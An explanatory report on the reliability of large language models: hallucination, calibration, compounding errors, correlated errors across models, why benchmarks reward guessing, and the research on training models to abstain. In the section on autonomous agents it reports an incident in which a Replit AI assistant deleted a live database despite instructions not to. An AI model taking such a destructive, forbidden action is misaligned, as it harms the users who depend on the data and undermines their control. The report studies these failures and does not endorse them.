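# Is Generative AI Reliable Enough to Scale Human Knowledge and Decision-Making?

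## What "reliable enough" means

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or computer code on request. The most important kind for knowledge and decisions is the large language model, which powers chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Doctors, lawyers, programmers and researchers ask these systems questions, have them draft documents, and sometimes let them take actions. The answers arrive in seconds, cost very little and are often right, but the wrong ones usually read just like the right ones. Having experts check everything means the technology saves them less time than it seems to. Without those checks, errors get through, and whether that is acceptable depends on the task.

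### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually a likely one, appends it and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The model learns to assign these probabilities in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model a very large amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings when its predictions are wrong. In post-training, developers reward outputs that people prefer, or outputs that are correct in fields such as mathematics and programming. Many recent models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and many products add web search.

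The basic loop has no step that checks a sentence against the facts. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) explains why the wording still comes out well. Spelling, grammar and politeness follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so models learn them almost perfectly. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, but even if the training text gives it once or never, the model can still complete the sentence with a well-formed date. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, ChatGPT offered a statistical bandwidth, Claude an investment fund and DeepSeek a group-buying scheme, all wrong. People who write confidently and in detail have often looked the matter up, so readers treat such prose as weak evidence of knowledge. That inference mostly fails for a language model, which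 can produce an invented detail as easily as a true one.

### Hallucination, accuracy and reliability

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". The word covers two different failures. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) separates faithfulness, meaning agreement with a supplied source, from factuality, meaning agreement with the world. In an example from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), an article says that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but a summary says that the FDA rejected it. This is a failure of faithfulness, which a reader can catch by checking the summary against the article. If the article itself had the year wrong, a summary that copied the year would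 be faithful but false, and the reader would need outside evidence to find the error.

Some researchers define hallucination more narrowly. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests, counts an output as a hallucination only if it conflicts with the input or with the training data, so a statement that has gone out of date since training doesn't count. That definition makes sense for diagnosing a model. The broader one, a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact, is more useful to someone about to act on the answer, because a superseded drug dose is as bad for them as an invented one.

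Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right. Abstention means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". OpenAI compared two of its small 2025 models on short factual questions. The newer one, from the GPT-5 family, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. o4-mini was slightly more accurate but gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Any "hallucination rate" also needs a stated denominator. The two models' rates are 26% and 75% of all questions, but 54% and 76% of the questions they answered, which is a much smaller gap.

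A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Calibration alone isn't enough to identify which answers to check. Users also need discrimination, the ability of confidence scores to separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer has perfect calibration but no discrimination.

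Reliability is a broader property than any of these. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) takes its account of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields. It uses twelve metrics to measure whether a system behaves the same way on repeated runs, whether it still works when conditions change slightly, and how predictable and how severe its failures are. Two systems with 90% accuracy can therefore differ greatly in reliability. If one always fails on the same recognisable tenth of tasks, a company can send those tasks to a person, but if the other fails at random, the company has to check everything or accept the errors.

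People rely on a model when they act on its output, whether or not they check it. Their reliance is appropriate when they follow the model where it is right and override it where it is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it, makes them less likely to override errors. Because teams differ in how well they judge when to override a model, the same model can be reliable enough for one team and not for another.

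### What scaling asks for

Scaling expertise means getting many more answers from each hour of expert attention. Suppose a specialist has 40 hours a week and needs an hour to read one assessment properly. If a model drafts 200 assessments a week, the specialist can read only 40 of them properly or spend 12 minutes on each.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on human oversight, expresses the constraint as V × L ≤ C, meaning that the volume of outputs times the review time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' capacity. Past that point, reviewers leave some outputs unread or read all of them less thoroughly, and more errors survive either way. Hiring helps only temporarily. If the reviewing load grows by 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays flat, doubling the number of reviewers delays that point by 2.6 years. Naito assumes that growth rate and hasn't calibrated the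 constraint on real institutions, but the paper cites evidence from patent offices that is consistent with it. When a promotion leaves an examiner with fewer hours per application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and on average those patents are less likely to be valid.

The more of the checking software can do, the less the checked share of work falls as volume grows. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which software can check 20% of the work and people have time to check half of the rest. The checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If the volume doubles and the staff stays the same, the share falls to 40%. If software can check everything, as it nearly can for a formal mathematical proof, the share stays at 100% whatever the volume.

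Outside such fields, checking tends to cost more than writing, even when a machine does both. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), a test built on AI-written misinformation, the cheapest models produced an article for about 0.1 cents, while fact-checking it with an AI agent cost over 20 cents in searches and computation. This is an unfavourable case, because the articles were deliberately false and the ratio is smaller when more expensive models write them. Still, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a general economic model on the same asymmetry. In that model, the scarce resource is people's capacity to verify, and firms profit from deploying unverified output because they keep the gains while others bear part of the risk. This is a theoretical prediction, and better checking tools or stricter liability could change it.

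How closely people read AI output is hard to measure. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* reports a survey in which 66% of AI outputs at work were used as produced or with minor revisions. Some of those outputs surely had a careful reader who found nothing to change, and Epoch AI warns that the amount of editing doesn't measure quality. A survey covered by Euronews (2025) gives more direct evidence, with 56% of employees saying they had made mistakes at work because they used AI without checking the facts.

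### Small error rates add up

Suppose a model writes a report with 200 factual claims, and each claim independently has a 1% chance of being false. The report will contain two false claims on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.99 to the power 200, or about 13%, so about 87% of such reports will contain at least one. For 95% of them to contain no false claims, the error rate per claim would have to fall to about one in 3,900.

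Review improves these odds more slowly than one might expect. A reviewer who fixes half of the false claims raises the chance of a report with no false claims from 13% to 37%, and one who fixes nine in ten raises it to 82%. The remaining errors matter more when claims depend on each other, because one false step in an argument can undermine the conclusion, while a false item in a list of separate facts leaves the others unaffected.

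The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but real errors often share a cause. A model might instead misread a central source in one report out of ten, get 20 claims wrong in that report, and make no other mistakes. It would still average two false claims per report, but 90% of its reports would have none.

The same thing happens across users, where it is more worrying. Say 10,000 doctors each need the dose of the same drug. If they work independently and 1% get it wrong, about 100 doctors err, and most of their colleagues have the right figure. If they all ask one model and it gives them all the same answer, there is a 99% chance that nobody errs and a 1% chance that everybody does. The expected number of errors is still 100, but if the model is wrong, every colleague has the same wrong dose, so neither asking one of them nor asking the model again would reveal the mistake.

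Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised it in 2021. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would.

Checking an answer with a second company's model helps, but less than it would if the two models made errors independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even after the researchers accounted for models sharing a developer. Some of the agreement may come from tempting wrong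 options or mistakes in the answer key, so the 60% figure probably overstates how often models share the same gaps in knowledge or reasoning.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with 20 firms, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been random and independent, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of that gap exists because firms agree about which candidates are weak, as they would without AI.

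Studies of forecasting report similar numbers, which are also hard to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. But a surprising event makes all forecasters, including humans, wrong in the same direction, so we can't conclude much about AI from these correlations without a human baseline. The result for copies of a single model is easier to interpret. When the errors of N forecasters have an average correlation ρ, the group is equivalent to about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between agents running on the same model, which makes ten of them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

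### Enough for what, and compared with what

The expected harm from one output is roughly the chance that it is wrong, times the chance that nobody catches the error, times the cost of an uncaught error. As a hypothetical example, suppose a tool for drafting emails errs 5% of the time, its users catch 80% of the errors, and each uncaught error costs $10. The expected loss is 10 cents per email. If a tool for drug doses errs only 0.1% of the time, but half its errors go uncaught and each of those costs $100,000, the expected loss is $50 per dose. That is 500 times the loss per email, even though the dosing tool errs one-fiftieth as often. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the difference in harm with a made-up acronym, which does little, and a made-up capacity limit for a lift, which could do a great deal.

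That expected loss should be compared with the loss from the realistic alternative, since a standard of perfection would rule out every human expert too. The alternative is usually a competent person with limited time who also makes mistakes, but sometimes it is nobody, as when a patient can't get an appointment. A fair comparison gives the AI and the person the same tasks and counts the errors that remain after each one's usual checks. Even equal error rates don't make the two interchangeable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that human professionals make mistakes, but adds that AI failures are less familiar, harder to predict and potentially much larger in scale, and that users tend to trust confident wording.

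Naito objects to comparing error rates at all in fields such as patents and court filings, where one bad approval can do serious damage. If a model halves the error rate and the volume triples, the number of errors rises by half. The objection seems right where most of the extra volume burdens other people, as additional lawsuits do. It is much weaker where each extra answer is worth something to the person who gets it. Someone who receives a decent answer to a tax question instead of none is usually better off, even though the total number of wrong tax answers has gone up.

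### Assisting a person and acting unattended

A coding assistant can be wrong fairly often and still save time if a programmer reviews each change it proposes before accepting or rejecting it. An AI agent (a model connected to software that lets it send emails, run programs or issue refunds) may act without such a review. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a system that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. They cite an incident in which an AI assistant from Replit, a software company, deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

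How much better unattended systems have to be is partly a matter of judgment. Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the same research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that high-stakes autonomous work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stop being a problem. An agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day would fail about once a day at 99.9% and once every hundred days at 99.999%. The authors doubt that language-model agents are on course to reach that range, but say they could be wrong.

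A system with a person nominally in charge may still act without meaningful review. Anthropic studied how people use Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users gave it more freedom, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. That can be sensible for code, because tests catch many faults and programmers can often reverse a change. A payment or a message to a patient is harder to take back, and a reviewer who approves one without reading it provides almost none of the protection that makes a 90% reliable assistant tolerable.

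## Why language models state falsehoods, and whether they must

Kalai and colleagues have the most developed explanation of why models hallucinate, circulated as a preprint in September 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026. They prove that pre-training leads a model to produce some falsehoods even if everything in the training text is true. They then argue that post-training could remove many of these falsehoods, but that developers compete on tests that reward guessing. Other researchers have published proofs that every language model must hallucinate, but those proofs rest on assumptions that make them less alarming than they sound.

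### Writing a valid text and recognising one

The theorem links two tasks, writing a valid text and judging whether a given text is valid. Any model that assigns probabilities to texts can also judge validity, by accepting the texts to which it assigns a high probability and rejecting the rest. If a model often misjudges validity this way, it must also often write invalid texts.

Take a finite set of plausible texts and split it into the valid ones, V, and the errors, E. Assume that the training text contains only valid ones. After pre-training, the "base model" gives each text a probability, and err is the total probability it gives to E, which is the chance that a text it writes contains an error. To test the judge, draw half the examples from the training distribution and half at random from E. The judge accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number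 of errors. The share of wrong verdicts is err_iiv, for "is it valid". The theorem then states:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid texts to errors, which is tiny for a birthday because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. The last term, δ, covers the texts to which the model assigns a probability above 1/|E|. It is the gap between their total probability in the training distribution and their total probability in the model's output. Pre-training pushes δ towards zero, because if the gap were large, scaling all those probabilities up or down together would improve the model's predictions. A small δ is a weak form of calibration that applies to the probabilities of whole texts, not to the confidence a model states in words.

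The factor of 2 arises from both kinds of mistake a judge can make. If the judge accepts an error, that text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the judging test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. If the judge rejects valid texts, their share of the judging test is half their share of the training distribution. The share of the model's output that falls below the 1/|E| threshold matches that training share to within δ. Valid texts below the threshold can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's total output, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the output below the threshold must be errors.

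A good model can judge spelling almost perfectly, so the bound is close to zero and uninformative. But it can judge a proposed birthday no better than a coin toss if the training text never mentions the person. In that case err_iiv is about one half, and the model is wrong nearly every time it gives a date.

A model that always writes "I don't know" never errs, and neither does one that only recites its error-free training text. Both have a large δ because they are bad at matching the distribution of language, which is the goal of pre-training. According to OpenAI's preprint, the argument applies to any model that developers fit to that distribution, not only to models that write one word at a time.

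### The birthday case

Alan Turing's "missing mass" estimator can be used to estimate how often a model will face a birthday it has never seen. The share of a sample that appears exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, then about 20% of the time the next birthday to come up will be one that the text lacks. A base model should therefore get at least about 20% of such facts wrong. These errors fall on the birthdays that never appear in the text. A model could memorise the birthdays that appear once, which are used here only to estimate how often a missing one will come up.

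Kalai and colleagues prove this by treating an unseen person's birthday as if it were drawn at random after training has finished. They can do so because nothing in the training text depends on that date, and no algorithm can anticipate a later random draw. The full lower bound on the error rate, which holds with 99% probability, is the share of one-off facts minus three corrections: 2/364 for birthdays, the miscalibration δ, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for a sample of N training examples. The last correction matters more than the usual summary of the result suggests. With δ at zero and 20% one-off facts, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% for a million examples and 19% for a billion. The bound is also close to the best possible, because a simple calibrated algorithm that memorises what it has seen and guesses the rest has an error rate almost exactly equal to the share of one-off facts.

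Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. A calibrated base model learns to say it as often as the writers did, but what the writers didn't know is a poor guide to what the model doesn't know.

The theorem assumes that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training examples and that each fact is independent of the others. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the questions follow a different distribution. There could be fewer errors when facts are related, since a model can sometimes infer a missing fact from the others. Experiments by Miao and Kearns, which Kalai and colleagues cite, largely confirm the link between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination.

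Language models also make errors that one-off facts don't explain. They have often invented references, even though books and articles tend to appear many times in training text, on web pages, CVs and publication servers. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because neural networks store such details less reliably than databases do. Letter counting is another example. OpenAI reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 each time. The model processes text as tokens rather than separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and found the single D. Better models can remove errors like these, but not errors about facts that no model can work out, such as a birthday that nobody recorded.

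### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it would otherwise invent a date, but most tests discourage abstaining. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. A random guess at someone's birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply may earn 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some hallucinations earns 5 or 6.

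Penalizing wrong answers can make abstaining a better choice than guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p)L, which is above zero only if p exceeds L/(1 + L). Answering is therefore worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t when L = t/(1 − t). This penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. With the 3-point penalty, an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and one with a 90% chance has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6.

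Penalties of this kind are old, and several national exams have used them. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an "open rubric", and doing so in the main benchmarks instead of in separate hallucination tests. A developer can't know whether a test-setter would deduct 1 point or 9 for an error, but a model can adjust its answers when the question states the penalty.

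Their experiment tested whether this would make a known remedy worth adopting. They gave four leading models from late 2025 the 4,326 short factual questions in a test called SimpleQA. The remedy was a consistency check, in which the model answers each question twice, judges whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table shows the average score per question before and after adding the check.

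| Model | Usual accuracy, no rule stated | Rule stated: errors cost 0 | Rule stated: errors cost 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under the usual scoring, adding the check lowers the accuracy of all four models. When the question states the rule, the check helps in every case. The middle column is weaker evidence than it looks, because with no penalty the researchers used a different version of the check, which picks the better of the two answers and never abstains. The check also helps when the penalty is unstated. With a 1-point penalty for errors and no rule in the question, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. So the penalty itself accounts for most of the change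 in a developer's incentive to add the check, and stating it mostly lets the model adjust its answers. Without the check, GPT-5 scored 0.18 with the rule in the question, compared with 0.05 without it.

Stating the rule was not enough, though. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. Instructions can also make a model abstain less often. When the question stated no rule, GPT-5-mini left 63.2% of questions unanswered and got 20.8% wrong. When told that only correct answers earned credit, it answered almost every question. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, but it got 76.7% wrong.

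The experiment shows that a scoring rule can determine whether a remedy looks like an improvement. It doesn't show how much of today's hallucination comes from leaderboards, since nobody trained a model under the new rules and compared it with one trained under the old. A developer can penalise errors in its own training, however public benchmarks score them. Its model may then look worse in headline comparisons, but a company can choose to accept that disadvantage.

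### The proof from computability

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) argues for a stronger conclusion. It treats a language model as a computable function, one that a program can calculate, from questions to answers. It assumes that a "ground truth" function gives exactly one correct answer to each question, and it counts any other answer as a hallucination.

The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that goes back to Georg Cantor. It lists the models in a family as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It then defines the correct answers so that the one for s₀ differs from h₀'s answer, the one for s₁ differs from h₁'s answer, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each question instead differs from the answers of every model listed up to that point, every model is wrong on infinitely many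 questions. More training data doesn't help, because the list can include each model at every stage of its training.

Later papers restate or strengthen the result. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) stresses that it holds for any architecture, training procedure or prompt. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves that there is a single ground truth on which every language model errs infinitely often.

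The second of these papers does not treat the theorem as settling how reliable models are in practice, and there are good reasons to agree. Failing on infinitely many questions does not imply failing often. A model that failed only on questions longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many of them, and hardly any user would notice. The proof also uses a ground truth constructed to contradict the models, and nothing suggests that the facts of medicine or law have that form. Finally, the definition of hallucination is so broad that it includes failing to list every possible string of a given length, a failure that is mostly due to running out of time.

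OpenAI replies that hallucinations are not inevitable, "because language models can abstain when uncertain". Xu and colleagues had already accepted that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but they argue that once it answers any question outside its training data, it will hallucinate "in some formal world". OpenAI's counterexample is a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and returns "I don't know" for everything else. Because the calculator handles sums it has never seen, Xu and colleagues could define a world in which 3 + 8 is not 11 and the system is wrong, though it is right in the actual world. Their theorem therefore does not rule out a system that never states a falsehood about our world, but OpenAI's example is extremely limited, and nobody has built a general assistant with the same property.

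### Validity against breadth

A second group of results concerns what a model can learn from examples alone. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) define a language as a set of valid strings and consider an unknown language from a known, possibly infinite list of candidates. An adversary reveals the language's strings one by one. The learner succeeds if, after some finite point, it produces only new strings that are valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a learner can always do this, even though Gold and Angluin had shown that learners often can't identify the language in this setting.

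*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm. The algorithm keeps a chain of candidate languages that fit all the examples so far, each contained in the one before, and produces strings from the smallest candidate it has reached. Eventually the chain includes the true language, and every later candidate is a subset of it, so from then on the algorithm produces only valid strings. But it may draw them from an ever smaller part of the language. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) recounts that Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether every such learner must narrow its output in this way.

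Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, define breadth as the ability to produce every valid string not yet seen. They conclude that if a learner can't identify the language from examples, no model that writes token by token can eventually achieve both breadth and full validity. This limit applies to most interesting lists of candidate languages.

A small example shows the trade-off. Suppose the valid strings are either all the whole numbers from 1 upwards or all of them except one, and the learner sees only valid numbers. If 5 hasn't appeared, it may be invalid or it may not have come up yet. The learner can guard against errors by always withholding the smallest number it hasn't seen. If 5 is invalid, the learner will eventually withhold 5 for good and make no more errors. If every number is valid, the learner will always be withholding a valid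 number.

In this example, safety requires giving up very little breadth, only one number at a time. The theorem alone doesn't establish whether a real model would have to give up a lot or a little. Kalavasis and colleagues show that the problem remains under some weaker requirements. Even a model that may miss finitely many valid strings fails if its output must eventually stop changing, whereas the example learner's output never stops changing if all numbers are valid.

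They also use the word hallucination differently from Xu and colleagues, excluding arithmetic slips and errors copied from the training data, both of which Xu and colleagues would count. The two "impossibility" results are about different failures, so one can't simply combine them as evidence for the same claim.

Abstention fits this second framework well, because the theorem allows a model to stay valid if it gives up breadth by declining to answer.

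### What search, tools and post-training change

Search gives a model facts it never learned, so it narrows the gaps in knowledge that cause the birthday errors. Xu and colleagues say their general theorem no longer applies when a model receives information about the truth from outside its training examples, such as from a database or search engine. They doubt only whether such aids will scale. Some problems cannot be solved by any program, whatever tools it has, and others would still take too long to solve, but a model can answer that it cannot solve them.

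Tools are less help against the breadth theorem, because it covers any system that writes token by token, including one that calls a code interpreter. But the theorem assumes that the learner sees only valid examples. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a learner that also sees strings marked as invalid can achieve both validity and breadth for any countable list of candidates. Post-training provides roughly this kind of feedback when people or programs mark answers as wrong. The proof concerns unlimited examples, so it shows that the obstacle can be removed in principle, but not how much feedback a developer would need.

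The lower bound on errors from Kalai and colleagues applies only to calibrated base models, so post-training also loosens it. A model that never errs must have a large δ, meaning that it is poorly calibrated, but developers are free to build such a model. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated after it.

The incentive argument still holds, because accuracy scoring rewards a guess even when a search finds nothing. Some questions also have no findable answer, so a system that answers everything will sometimes be wrong. It can avoid stating falsehoods if it is allowed to abstain and can identify which questions not to answer.

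### Training models to abstain

In 2026 two groups tried to teach small open models directly to say "I don't know". Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the rewards its answers earn. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one −1, and "I don't know" a value that they varied. On medical exam questions, Qwen-3-4B at first got 67.5% right and 32.5% wrong. After training with a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, it got 48.0% right and 10.3% wrong, and abstained on 41%.

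Whether that is an improvement depends on the penalty for wrong answers. The untrained model, when given "I don't know" as an option, got 65.4% of the questions right and 27.3% wrong. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, that model and the trained one both score about 38 points per 100 questions. If it loses 3, the untrained model scores −16.5 and the trained one +17.1. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little.

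The reward for abstaining was also hard to set. With the same 0.3 reward, a smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, abstained on every question. On open-ended mathematics, Granite never abstained when trained with reinforcement learning alone, because it almost never tried "I don't know" and so was never rewarded for it. Jha and colleagues then trained it, before reinforcement learning, on examples in which "I don't know" replaced 30% of the correct answers. Its wrong answers fell from 50% to 26%, but its right answers also fell, from 50% to 35%.

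*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with a separate "selector" that estimates whether an answer is correct and decides whether to show it. Like the penalty of Kalai and colleagues, the paper's scoring rule makes answering worthwhile only above a stated confidence. The paper tested the larger Qwen3-14B at confidence thresholds of 65% and 85%.

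None of the changes tested in twelve reinforcement-learning runs gave a consistent gain. One likely difficulty resembles the problem with Granite. The method compares several sampled responses to the same question. If every response gives an answer, the penalty for answering is the same for each and cancels out, so the model doesn't learn when to abstain.

The selector worked better than a simple filter based on the model's own confidence. On TriviaQA, a test of trivia questions, the filter showed answers to 20.2% of questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The selector showed answers to 30.9% of questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong, which is about 26 right and 4 or 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. With no filter and only an instruction stating the threshold, the model gave about 45 right and 34 wrong answers per 100 questions, so the selector removed most of the errors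 but also over 40% of the right answers.

The gain didn't carry over well to a second set of questions, NQ-Open. There, 43.0% of the answers that the selector let through were wrong, and the system scored slightly below one that always abstains. Automatic grading makes both models look somewhat worse than they are, because it rejects correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. When Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses by hand, the TriviaQA gain held, but they still couldn't show that answering beat abstaining on NQ-Open.

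### How a model commits to an answer

A model may fail to abstain because it has no internal signal that it should, or because it has one and answers anyway. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found evidence of the second explanation in ten models from five families. They used unanswerable questions, such as ones that depend on a missing document. Just before each model wrote its first word, they compared the scores of the most likely opening for an answer and the most likely opening for an abstention. The higher score predicted whether the model answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

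The gap between the two scores was usually smaller for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which questions they couldn't answer. They still leaned towards answering 27% of these questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the components of each network responsible for the decision, by learning which ones they could switch off without affecting it. A small share of the components, a median of 5.2%, mattered most. Those that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers and build up a lead, which the later ones that favour abstaining are often too weak to overturn.

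Moderately strengthening the late components cut unsupported answers by about a third but raised needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even a thousandfold boost left some unsupported answers. A small separate classifier that reads the same components did better. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, 12.2 points more than the models alone, and cut needless abstentions to 12.7%. Like Terven and colleagues' selector, it succeeds by leaving the model unchanged and deciding separately what to do with its answer.

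The main experiments used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the classifier also helped in two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion. The study doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, such as when someone's birthday is on record but the model never learned it.

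## How often models state falsehoods in tests

Published hallucination rates for language models run from under 1% to over 90%, and much of that range comes from differences between tests. Summarising a document is far easier than recalling an obscure tax rule. Test instructions also differ in whether they tell models to guess or not to guess. The rate may be a share of all questions, of attempted answers, of sentences, or only of the questions a model did not answer correctly.

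### Recall without sources

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs AA-Omniscience, a test in which models answer factual questions from memory, without search or documents. The original version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*) had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. For example, it changed a vague question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law to one about a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

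The answers in this test are short, usually a name, a date or a number. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which the answer key lists as 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A second model grades the answers, marking "24.8" as right, "25" as partly right and "28.0" as wrong, and counting "I'm not certain" as an abstention. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, so models make the errors in this test despite a warning.

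If c, i, p and a are the percentages of questions that a model gets right, gets wrong, gets partly right and doesn't attempt, the two main results are:

score = c − i

hallucination rate = i / (i + p + a)

The score runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the share of false answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly.

In November 2025 Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score, 4.8, and only three of 36 models scored above zero. A model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Gemini 3 Pro soon raised the record to 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

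Claude Fable 5.2 currently leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon (at its medium reasoning setting) have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. This new version of the test has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis dropped the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had made public, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or had errors. Most models score lower on the new version than on the previous one, and scores on the two are not directly comparable.

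### What a score of 67 means

Fable 5.2, the highest-scoring model, got 79% of questions right and scored 67. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model got 79 − 67 = 12% of all questions wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of the questions it didn't get right that it answered falsely, is therefore 12/21, or about 57%. Artificial Analysis rounds both published figures, so the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

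Of its answers that were clearly right or clearly wrong, 12 in 91 (13%) were wrong, so the 57% figure should not be read as the share of its answers that are false. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a 91% hallucination rate for an earlier Google model, and the same caution applies. A model with that rate that gets half the questions right is wrong on 91% of the other half, or about 46% of all questions. That is still a poor result, but it is about half the headline figure.

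Gemini 4 Argon is the clearest example of a cautious model. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives it a score of 46, which implies that it answered 48% of questions correctly and 2% incorrectly. For Claude Opus 5.5, the article gives only a score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%, but the other figures follow from them. If c is the accuracy in percent and h is the hallucination rate as a fraction, then score = c − h(100 − c), so c = (48 + 50)/1.5, or about 65%.

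| Model (version 1.1) | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 21% |
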